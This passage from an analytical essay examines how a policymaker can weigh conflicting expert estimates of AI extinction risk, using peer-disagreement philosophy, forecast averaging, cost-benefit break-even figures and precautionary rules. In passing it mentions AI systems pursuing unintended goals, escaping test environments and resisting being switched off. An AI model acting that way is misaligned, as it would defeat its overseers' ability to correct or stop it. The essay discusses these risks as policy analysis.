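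AI 2027 made some predictions closer to the question of control, but they are hard to grade. It predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and its authors now put the lead among American companies at zero to two months. A closer race probably makes it harder for any one company to slow down, so in this respect reality looks more dangerous than the scenario. AI 2027 also predicted that chatbots in ordinary use would stop producing incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, may count against that prediction, but users had provoked part of it and the authors can't decide. They admit that the scenario's description of how companies try to give AI the right goals was already true when they wrote it, so it deserves very little credit as a forecast.

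## How should an outsider combine conflicting expert opinions?

A minister who must make a decision about AI this year can't wait until 2030 to see whose forecasts were right. She has conflicting estimates from people who know far more about the subject than she does. Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler problem, in which two people equally well placed to answer a question disagree.

### When equals disagree

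Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates $43 each and the other calculates $45. They have done this for years, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen thinks both friends should now treat the two answers as about equally likely.

He also describes a case that is closer to the argument about AI. Two doctors have two theories that could explain a patient's illness. One theory is simpler, and the other fits the data slightly better. The doctor who cares more about simplicity gives the simpler theory 65%, and her colleague, who cares more about fit, gives it 35%. Both attitudes look reasonable, so the doctors might agree to differ. But if the simpler theory requires an excruciating treatment, a doctor who admits that her colleague's view has just as much support can hardly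 order that treatment just because she holds the other view. The sceptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate differed in much the same way, since one side put more trust in historical comparison and the other in theory.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) calls the general rule the "equal weight view" and defends it with an argument about horse races. Two friends with equally good eyesight judge a long series of close finishes without learning the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident in his own verdict every time they disagree, then after a hundred disagreements he should conclude that he was right in about 70 of them and is therefore the better judge. But he has learned only that they often disagree, which is no evidence that he is better.

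Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that this rule ignores the original evidence. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues, who each check it independently and declare it unsound. She should become less confident, even though the proof is correct. But a correct proof is extremely strong evidence, and one colleague's mistake doesn't cancel it. In Kelly's view, what she should believe depends both on the argument and on other people's verdicts, which count for more as more people judge independently.

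Neither view requires Hinton and LeCun to adopt a position midway between theirs. Elga discusses two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann has no neutral basis for judging Beth her equal on the subject. AI experts have a similar problem, because someone who thinks machines will never have aims of their own will probably distrust the judgement of someone who expects them to seek power. So the participants in the Institute's debate may have been reasonable to keep their original views.

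The minister gets less help. Elga tells her to defer to each adviser in proportion to the chance that the adviser would be right in a disagreement, but says he has no substantive answer to how she should estimate that chance. Kelly's view helps someone who can recognise a good argument, which the minister often can't do. She also has no estimate of her own to adjust.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists things that make someone better placed to answer a question, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and freedom from bias. Different people often have different advantages. In the Institute's debate, the sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project, but the concerned group included specialists in AI safety. The minister can't avoid making a choice by suspending judgement. The encyclopedia describes a doctor who can't decide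 between surgery and medication. While she keeps investigating, she has in effect decided against surgery.

### Three ways to average

Suppose the minister gives both sides equal weight anyway. At the end of the debate, the median sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The simple average is about 10%. If she instead converts both figures to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), takes their geometric mean (the square root of their product) and converts the result back to a probability, she gets 1.7%.

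With more experts, she can choose from three common methods. The mean is the ordinary average, and the median is the middle estimate. For the geometric mean of odds, she multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the fifth root if there are five experts, and converts the result back into a probability. The table shows how the three results change when one of five experts revises their estimate.

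| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The lowest becomes one in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| The lowest becomes zero | 13.2% | 5% | 0% |
| The highest becomes 99% | 23.0% | 5% | 8.2% |

The mean is correct if exactly one of the experts is right and the minister has no idea which. If 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% of the balls in five bags are black, and someone picks a bag at random and draws a ball, the chance that it is black is the mean, 13.2%. But one confident expert can dominate the result. Here the expert who said 50% accounts for 10 of the 13.2 percentage points.

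The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend if all five experts have looked at the same evidence and each has misread it, giving odds that are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Such errors tend to cancel out when she multiplies the odds, but not when she adds the percentages. Another advantage is that if all five learn something that triples their odds, the combined odds also triple, whereas the odds implied by the average percentage only double.

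Very low answers have a huge effect on a geometric mean, and a single zero makes it zero. This is a problem because people are bad at telling one in a thousand from one in a million. In the 2022 tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction risk from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding zeros.

The median is the figure that as many experts would vote to raise as to lower. Nobody can move it much by exaggerating, so it suits a minister who suspects that some answers are careless or strategic. But the median would still be 5% if the two most worried experts both said 99%, and she would surely want to know if they had.

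*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on the future of AI, shows how much the choice of average can matter. Its author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject. Asked directly for the chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone builds AGI, they gave an average of 23.2%. The author also asked them for the probability of each of six steps towards catastrophe and combined the answers into many artificial forecasts. The geometric mean of odds of these forecasts was 1.6%, the essay's headline figure. A reader pointed out that the ordinary mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%, six times as high.

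To calculate odds, the author had to change answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, so someone who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who wrote 100%. The essay's main argument, though, is that any single average is misleading and that people should look at the whole distribution.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reached a similar conclusion about AI Impacts' 2023 data on when AI will automate human work. He chose the median but had "very low" confidence that it improved on the mean. The geometric mean of odds roughly matched the mean only after he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered those above 90% to 90%. He was much surer that a summary should show the range of answers. For example, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

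The minister can reasonably use one method to summarize each camp and another to combine the camps. People in the same camp have mostly seen the same evidence and read it in similar ways, so the median or the geometric mean of odds is a fair summary of what they think. If she then wants to allow for either camp being right, she should take a mean of the camps' estimates, weighted by how much she trusts each.

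### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who taught at Delft in the Netherlands, developed a way to base such weights on performance. In his "classical model", described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts first answer test questions, often ten or more, whose answers the organisers already know. Each question asks for a quantity, and the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

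With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much as the actual expert did. An expert whose results are 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores 0.97. An overconfident expert whose results are 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores 0.006, because the truth fell outside the stated range eight times instead of the expected two.

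Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges because a very wide range, such as "between one and a million", is rarely useful. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and analysts usually ignore anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Even if the overconfident expert's information score were twice the other expert's, the other expert would get about 99% of the weight.

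Volcanologists have used the method to advise on the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. It suits their field because they can write test questions about volcanoes that have already erupted. Nobody can write a similar test about AI takeovers. Questions about benchmark scores or computing costs have known answers, but they test knowledge of AI progress. Most of the dispute is about what goals AI will have and how people will respond.

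Which group scores better could also depend on the choice of questions, since in the 2022 tournament the AI experts did better on questions about AI and the superforecasters did better on those about green technology.

Cooke's model might work better on smaller questions within the larger one. Experts could estimate how many days a company takes to notice an escaped agent, or what share of deliberately planted faults its safety auditors find. Researchers could learn the answers within a year or two, and the answers would at least bear on whether anyone would stop a dangerous system.

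### The argument from partial trust

The minister may be able to conclude that the risk is not negligible without knowing which camp is right. Suppose she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the concerned researchers' estimate of 20% is correct. Even if she assumes the risk is zero if they are wrong, her own estimate has to be at least 2% (10% of 20%). To bring it down to 0.1%, she would have to be at least 99.5% sure that they are wrong.

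The next table uses the two medians from the Institute's debate, 0.12% and 20%. The last column shows the result if she combines odds instead.

| Trust in the concerned group | Weighted mean | Weighted geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

With 10% trust, the two methods differ by a factor of ten, so a sceptic could try to avoid this conclusion by combining odds. But if "10% trust" means a 10% chance that the group is right, the laws of probability require the mean. The sceptic would have to mean something else by it, for example that both groups have misread the same evidence and the concerned group's view should get a tenth of the weight in correcting the error. That position is coherent, but it is hard to hold if one thinks the concerned group might be right.

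The argument also limits very high estimates. Someone who is 99% sure of disaster, but gives the sceptics a 10% chance of being right, can't hold an overall estimate above about 90% without contradicting themselves. Proportionally, though, the argument moves low estimates far more than high ones. Giving the sceptics a 10% chance of being right lowers an estimate of 20% only to 18%, while giving the concerned group the same chance raises an estimate of 0.12% more than seventeenfold.

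That makes the argument look too easy. By the same reasoning, a sect that is certain the world will end next year would add a percentage point to the estimate of anyone who gave its view 1% weight, and a group could gain influence by announcing a higher number.

An outsider's trust in experts should depend partly on what they claim. Elga would believe his weather forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would think she had gone mad. If a group raises its estimate from 20% to 99% and the minister's trust in it falls from 10% to 1%, the group's contribution to her total estimate falls from 2% to about 1%.

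An outsider can also test her method on past alarms. If she would have given 2% to each of 150 unrelated alarms and none came true, her method probably overestimates risk. She would have to use alarms about smaller disasters, because nobody would be left to record an extinction warning that came true.

So a group needs to give outsiders a reason to listen other than an alarming estimate of the risk. Goldman's tests help with individual experts. For a group, it matters whether outsiders can check some of its claims, whether it has correctly predicted things that other people thought unlikely, and what informed opponents think after studying its case. After the Institute's debate, at least one of the sceptics put the risk as high as 2%. Informed opponents of a doomsday sect would be unlikely to give its prediction that much credence.

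The concerned researchers' claim that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended does well on these tests, because other people have seen it happen. Their claim that such a system would kill everyone does less well. The minister can't determine from the tests whether the researchers deserve 10% trust or 3%. If she gives them 3%, the lowest probability of extinction she can consistently believe is 0.6%.

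### How many opinions are there?

Kelly warns that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence," which matters if the minister sets her weights by counting the experts on each side. Kelly's example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Nearly all the philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford believed there was an important difference between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while most of those who trained at Harvard rejected that distinction. Presumably they picked up these views from their teachers, much like the followers in Goldman's warning about counting supporters.

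If *n* equally accurate estimates have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. The right-hand column uses 1,580 experts, the number of replies AI Impacts analysed from its 2024 survey.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 1,580 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 94 |
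| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, the extra 1,570 experts add less information than one independent opinion would. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because that would require knowing the true risk. But some shared influences are easy to find. Many AI safety researchers have read the same few books, and superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened. In the 2022 tournament, the organisers gave participants earlier experts' estimates where they existed. A large survey is still useful, because it shows how common each view is.

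Averaging can also mislead when experts have already adjusted their estimates for each other's views. Hinton's usual public figure, for example, is presumably lower than his "independent personal assessment" because he takes account of colleagues who disagree. A minister who averages his public figure with theirs counts those colleagues twice. She would do better to ask each expert for the estimate they would give if they didn't know anyone else's.

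Language models are an extreme example of shared sources. In November 2026, Julian Kauk of the University of Jena asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment, repeating each query five times. His paper, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median answer of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models answering between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of human researchers who answered the same question in 2023 gave answers from 0% to 70%.

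Developers train the models on much of the same text, which probably includes the published polls, so their answers can't be treated like those of 241 independent experts. If they could, the margin of error on their mean of 10.2% would be only about 0.6 percentage points. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations. Newer models' answers were also closer to each other than older models' answers were. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train the models to behave.

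More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so they may assess the danger better. They may also just have memorized more of what worried people have written. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates, although it made them less certain. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

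Until someone does that, an official who asks five chatbots about the risk will probably get five answers near 10%. She should count them as one opinion at most, and if she has already read the surveys, the answers probably add nothing new.

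## When does a disputed risk justify a costly policy?

A government can often decide on a measure without settling how likely extinction is. It needs to know whether the probability is high enough to justify the measure. Sometimes all the serious estimates fall on the same side of that threshold, and then the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

### The break-even probability

The usual way to find that point is to compare expected values. A measure pays for itself if:

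probability of extinction × share of that probability the measure removes × loss > cost

US agencies routinely value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Such values come from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, the deaths of the 340 million people now living in the United States would alone be a loss of $3,400 trillion, more than a century of the country's income.

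Suppose a measure removes a tenth of the risk. Its break-even probability is then its cost divided by $340 trillion.

| Cost of the measure | Cost per American | Break-even probability | Pays at 0.38%? | Pays at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $88 | 0.009% | Yes | Yes |
| $3 trillion | $8,800 | 0.9% | No | Yes |

The last two columns use the median estimates from the 2022 tournament, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth about $1.3 trillion at 0.38% and about $10 trillion at 3%. The two groups' disagreement therefore matters only for measures that cost between those sums, since cheaper ones are worth the money on both estimates and more expensive ones on neither.

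The example gives no value to future generations, or to the other eight billion people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that a democratic government doesn't need to appeal to future generations, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. One popular argument for preventing extinction counts the interests of everyone who might ever live, and it implies that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on that argument.

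The example slightly oversimplifies the timing. Both estimates cover the period up to 2100, by which time most Americans now alive will have died of other causes. The calculation therefore assumes that any disaster comes fairly soon, or that the government counts whoever is alive when it comes.

### What would the money achieve?

The weakest number in the example is the assumed one-tenth reduction in extinction risk, since nobody has measured how much any policy lowers it. Jones's paper shows how much the result depends on this number.

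Jones uses the same value of a life, $10 million. At that value, a person should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the money removed the whole risk, this would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year for twenty years. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

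Jones's model assumes that money can do less. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Half of that risk can't be removed at any level of spending, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. People in this case are assumed to care only about their own lives. Jones calculates that they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, including a starting risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was low or the spending did little.

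The baseline result is hard to reconcile with its inputs. Spending a year's GDP would cost each American about $85,000 and, by assumption, cut a 1% risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The first dollars achieve slightly more than the average, but each still buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so spending nothing seems best. The March 2025 version of the paper apparently gets 15.8% by weighing the benefit of ten years' spending against one year's lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the risk has to be about 2.5% before any spending is worthwhile.

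Jones's assumption about effectiveness also changes the earlier example. If spending a year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk, $3 trillion removes about 3.5% of it instead of 10%, and $30 billion removes about 0.04%. Both measures then break even at a risk of about 2.5%, so the 3% estimate still supports both, but the 0.38% estimate now supports neither. The first $30 billion could easily remove more risk than this, because governments may have neglected some cheap and effective precautions. But someone who wants the money still has to explain what it would buy, however high their p(doom) is.

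A measure can also backfire, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer. If it has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth, it removes only 2% of the risk on average, so both break-even points in the table become five times as high. The $30 billion measure is still worth its cost if the risk is 0.38%, but the $3 trillion one is no longer worth it even if the risk is 3%.

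### What would society lose by going without AI?

Some measures cost little money but delay the benefits of AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how large a risk of extinction those benefits could justify. In the paper's model, society chooses once whether to use advanced AI. Consumption grows at 2% a year without it and 10% with it, but using it carries a one-time risk at the start that everyone dies.

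The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Each figure in the table is the highest risk of extinction that society should accept. In the first row, each doubling of income improves people's lives by about as much as the last. In the second row, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and in the third row, a quarter as much.

| Value of each further doubling of income | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
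|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Two officials who agree that the risk is 10% could therefore disagree about whether to accept it, without either being wrong about AI. In the lower rows, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Longer lives justify much more risk, because the gain and the possible loss are both measured in years of life.

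Jones finds that concern for future generations can make society more or less cautious, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. In the middle row, with infinite income, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because all future generations would live longer too.

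The superforecasters' 0.38% is below every figure in the table, and the experts' 3% is above only two of them, so someone who accepts the experts' median might still prefer AI to no AI. But this result is a poor guide to most real decisions, because the society in Jones's model must choose between using AI immediately and never using it. He leaves out safety work and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of the model for readers in the effective altruism movement, adds the possibility of a pause and of growth that doesn't come from AI, and finds that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks.

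Jones's medical assumption gives a way to estimate how many deaths a pause would cause. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay would mean extra deaths equal to 0.5% of the population, or 1.7 million Americans. A one-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by half a percentage point to save as many lives. Someone who puts the risk at 3% would need the pause to remove a sixth of it, while someone who puts it at 0.38% couldn't justify the pause even if it removed the risk entirely. But it is very optimistic to assume that AI would halve the death rate immediately, and most people who die in an ordinary year are old and lose fewer years of life than the average victim of an extinction would. If the medical gains were a tenth as large, the pause would have to lower the risk by only 0.05 percentage points.

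### Acting on the worst case

All these calculations need at least a rough probability. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and former regulator, considers what to do without one. A known range can be enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it, even if nobody can say where in the range the benefits lie. Similarly, to justify the $30 billion measure, a government need only believe that the risk is above 0.009%, provided that the measure removes a tenth of it. The method fails when the range is so wide that it includes both enormous benefits and enormous losses. Sunstein thinks it would be arbitrary to treat every possibility as equally likely in that case, because having no information about the probabilities is no reason to think them equal.

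Another response is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In the first you either win $100 or get shot, and in the second you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks wiser.

Maximin is absurdly timid as a general rule, since it would keep people indoors for life. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives them roughly as follows:

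1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes they can't accept.
4. The threats are realistic.

Extinction meets the third condition. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can produce a reliable estimate, that would help to meet the first. Sceptics and concerned researchers disagree about the fourth. The second depends on the policy. Few Americans would miss $88, but a permanent halt to AI would deprive them of any cures and prosperity it might have brought. Gardiner's principle may therefore support a safety programme but not a ban.

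Sunstein objects that a rule limited in this way risks being trivial, since nobody needs a principle to justify avoiding a catastrophe for almost nothing. Real precautions are expensive, and removing AI's worst dangers would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He adds that two of the standard examples of justified precaution, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date. His first objection is a little too strong, because governments often decline to spend modest sums on uncertain threats, and following even a limited rule would change that. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) criticizes Gardiner on different grounds, arguing that a collection of practical habits from navigation captures people's intuitions about precaution better than any single rule.

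Maximin also has an odd consequence when a precaution might fail. The encyclopedia describes a dying lake that people could treat with a chemical that is mildly harmful to animals. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake, the lake would recover anyway, or it would die even if treated. Experts disagree about AI in much the same way. If a disaster counts as −1,000 and a safety measure counts as −10, the worst outcome is −1,010 with the measure and −1,000 without it, so maximin rejects the measure.

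| | The measure prevents disaster | AI was safe anyway | Disaster happens regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the measure | −10 | −10 | −1,010 |
| Don't adopt it | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

Maximin rejects the measure, because the worst outcome is to pay for it and die anyway. People recommend maximin for its caution, but it rejects every precaution that costs something and might not work. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the best one in the same column and picks the choice whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adopting the measure falls short by at most 10, while not adopting it can fall short by 990, so this rule favours the measure. Expected value favours it if there is more than a 1% chance that the first column describes the real situation.

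Under maximin, the government acts on the most pessimistic view it takes seriously, however few experts hold it. Under minimax regret, it considers each view but not how likely that view is to be right. Of the three rules, only expected value depends on how much the government trusts each group of experts.

### Can precaution forbid regulation as well?

Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle defeats itself, because regulation carries risks too. Restricting AI in one country might let a more reckless country take the lead, and it might delay medicines that would save lives. If a government must avoid every course that could end in catastrophe, it can neither regulate AI nor leave it unregulated.

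We can add a fourth column to the lake table for the case where the measure itself causes the disaster by putting a careless rival ahead. Adopting the measure could then turn out to be worse than the alternative by 1,010, so minimax regret switches to rejecting it. Anyone who can think of a way for a policy to backfire could use this method to veto it.

The objection defeats rules that react to any imaginable disaster, but it is much less effective against weaker versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This wording doesn't forbid governments from regulating or from choosing not to. The objection applies more strongly to the Wingspread statement of 1998, which came from a meeting of scientists, lawyers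 and activists. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity, and it isn't obvious why regulating AI shouldn't count as one.

Gardiner's fourth condition also helps, because it requires a realistic story of how the policy leads to catastrophe. If there are realistic stories on both sides, the government has to judge which is more likely. It can sometimes do that without knowing either probability. Requiring companies to report accidents is more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one, whatever the chance of disaster. No one can say that with any confidence about one country halting its research alone, so the objection to that policy is much stronger.

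The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a compromise between maximin and expected value. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), she argues that policymakers should give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, while still counting the good ones. One of her formulas squares the probability of the better outcome. If survival has a 99% chance, it gets a weight of 98%, and extinction gets 2%, twice its probability. The $3 trillion measure would then break even at an extinction risk of about 0.44% instead of 0.9%. A superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% still wouldn't justify the measure, but a government slightly more cautious than this formula could adopt it on that estimate.

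Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ about how much extra weight to give bad outcomes. She says that someone choosing for people whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She is writing about future victims of climate change, but people who haven't been asked about AI are in a similar position. Her principle requires probabilities, whereas Gardiner's is for cases without them. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes these two reasons for focusing on the worst case. A government can choose to be cautious about a risk it knows well, or it can be pessimistic because it doesn't know the risk.

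### When waiting pays

A government that can't tell who is right might prefer to wait and find out. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more "option value". Option value matters most when one of the choices is irreversible.

Suppose a company wants to release a powerful AI that has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it isn't, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Waiting a year for tests reduces the benefit of a safe system from 100 to 90. The tests never give false alarms.

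| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 45 |
| Wait, and tests catch every dangerous system | 85.5 |
| Wait, and tests catch half of them | 60.5 |
| Wait, and tests catch none | 35.5 |

Waiting is worthwhile here if the tests catch at least about one in five dangerous systems. Waiting a year without learning anything is a pure loss. The disagreement about risk still matters, because if the chance of danger is below about 1%, even perfect tests don't justify waiting.

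*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) builds a fuller model of the same idea. In the model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

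In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt first and the others follow as the estimated chance of disaster falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one.

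If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices comparatively little. Sectors where the damage would be small should instead adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

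Unregulated companies adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems. If that is impractical, temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors is still better than not regulating it.

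The model supports caution about adopting AI, but it has little bearing on extinction, because its economy survives the disaster and many sectors go back to the old technology. It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however much it uses AI. If people learn mainly by using it, some early adoption is worth the risk, as the two economists acknowledge. The policy the model supports would slow adoption rather than research, so it would not protect against an accident in a developer's own tests, like the one in July 2026.

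### When waiting is the irreversible choice

"Waiting for evidence" can mean waiting to release AI or waiting to regulate it. The argument from option value can favour delaying release but count against delaying regulation, because a delayed release keeps options open that may be lost if the regulator waits instead. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies. A government that waits to learn whether published weights are dangerous may find out too late to act. It may also act too late if an AI has learned to resist being switched off.

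Restrictions can also do irreversible harm. If a pause delays a treatment that AI would have found, lifting the pause won't bring back the people who died without the treatment. Until 2023, the US government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis allowed agencies to consider deferring a decision while they collected data, but warned that deferral would also have costs. Sunstein points out that an agency needs the missing information to work out whether the delay is worthwhile.

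A government deciding whether to wait for more evidence should consider whether it will arrive before an irreversible step. Evidence about a particular system, such as whether it escapes from a secure test environment, can arrive within months. Experts probably won't agree about extinction risk that quickly, since resolving even the best crux from the Forecasting Research Institute's debate would probably close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. So a government might sensibly wait six months for a test result, but it has little reason to wait for a consensus.

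### Tiny probabilities and unwilling payers

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence is, because the possible reward is infinite. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about extinction. In those arguments, the loss includes everyone who might ever live and is so large that any probability above zero makes preventing extinction everybody's top priority.

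Suppose the future would hold a thousand trillion people, and a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them. On average it saves a thousand lives, worth $10 billion. Anyone with an implausible plan could ask for that much money, and nobody could show that one in a trillion was too high. If only living Americans count, the same project is worth $3,400. The break-even example therefore avoids the worst of this problem, because its loss is finite and its measures are no longer worth their cost when the probability is low enough.

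Narayanan and Kapoor don't think leaving out future people is enough, because with billions of living people at stake, even a 1% risk would justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. The example partly supports them, since $3 trillion is a drastic sum and breaks even at 0.9%. But this is a reason to distrust the 1%, and doesn't show that the multiplication is wrong.

A milder form of Pascal's problem remains even for the cheap measure, whose break-even probability is about 1 in 11,000. A hundred groups could each claim a threat more likely than that and ask for $30 billion, for a total of $3 trillion. A government needs some way to turn most of them down, and probability estimates don't help much, because nobody can tell a 1 in 5,000 risk from a 1 in 50,000 one. A more practical test is whether anyone has seen part of the danger happen, and whether the proposed measure has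 been shown to work on that part.

The other objection is that expected value can be unfair, because it adds up costs regardless of who pays them or whether they agree to. It therefore ignores Narayanan and Kapoor's rule against restricting freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. A $30 billion restriction might cost every American $88, or it might ruin a few hundred small companies that build on open models. The companies would have a much stronger complaint, which a government could partly answer by spreading the cost through taxes or compensating them.

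The objection also becomes stronger as the break-even probability rises. If the $30 billion measure removes a tenth of the risk, people can support it whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.38%, 3% or 20%, so the government doesn't have to endorse any of those beliefs. Some reasonable people put the chance below 0.009% and would still object, but the government could fund almost nothing if every reasonable objector had a veto. Most of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, however, gave estimates too low to justify the $3 trillion measure, so a government that imposed it on these grounds would be making people pay for a belief that many careful forecasters reject.

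## Which measures can both sides support, and what have governments done?

Governments can act on many proposals without deciding which experts are right about extinction risk, and most of what they have done so far is of this kind. For example, requiring companies to report when their AI breaks into someone else's computers is useful even if AI never kills anybody. A ban on training larger models, however, is justified only if the danger is considerable.

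### Three kinds of measure

CFG, a European think tank, looked for policies that don't depend on one forecast. It imagined five futures for AI, including a market dominated by a few companies, a race between the United States and China, and international cooperation. It then listed twenty policy options that it judged would work well in all five. We can test measures against extinction risk in a similar way, by asking how large the risk must be to justify each one.

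| When it is worth the cost | Examples | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
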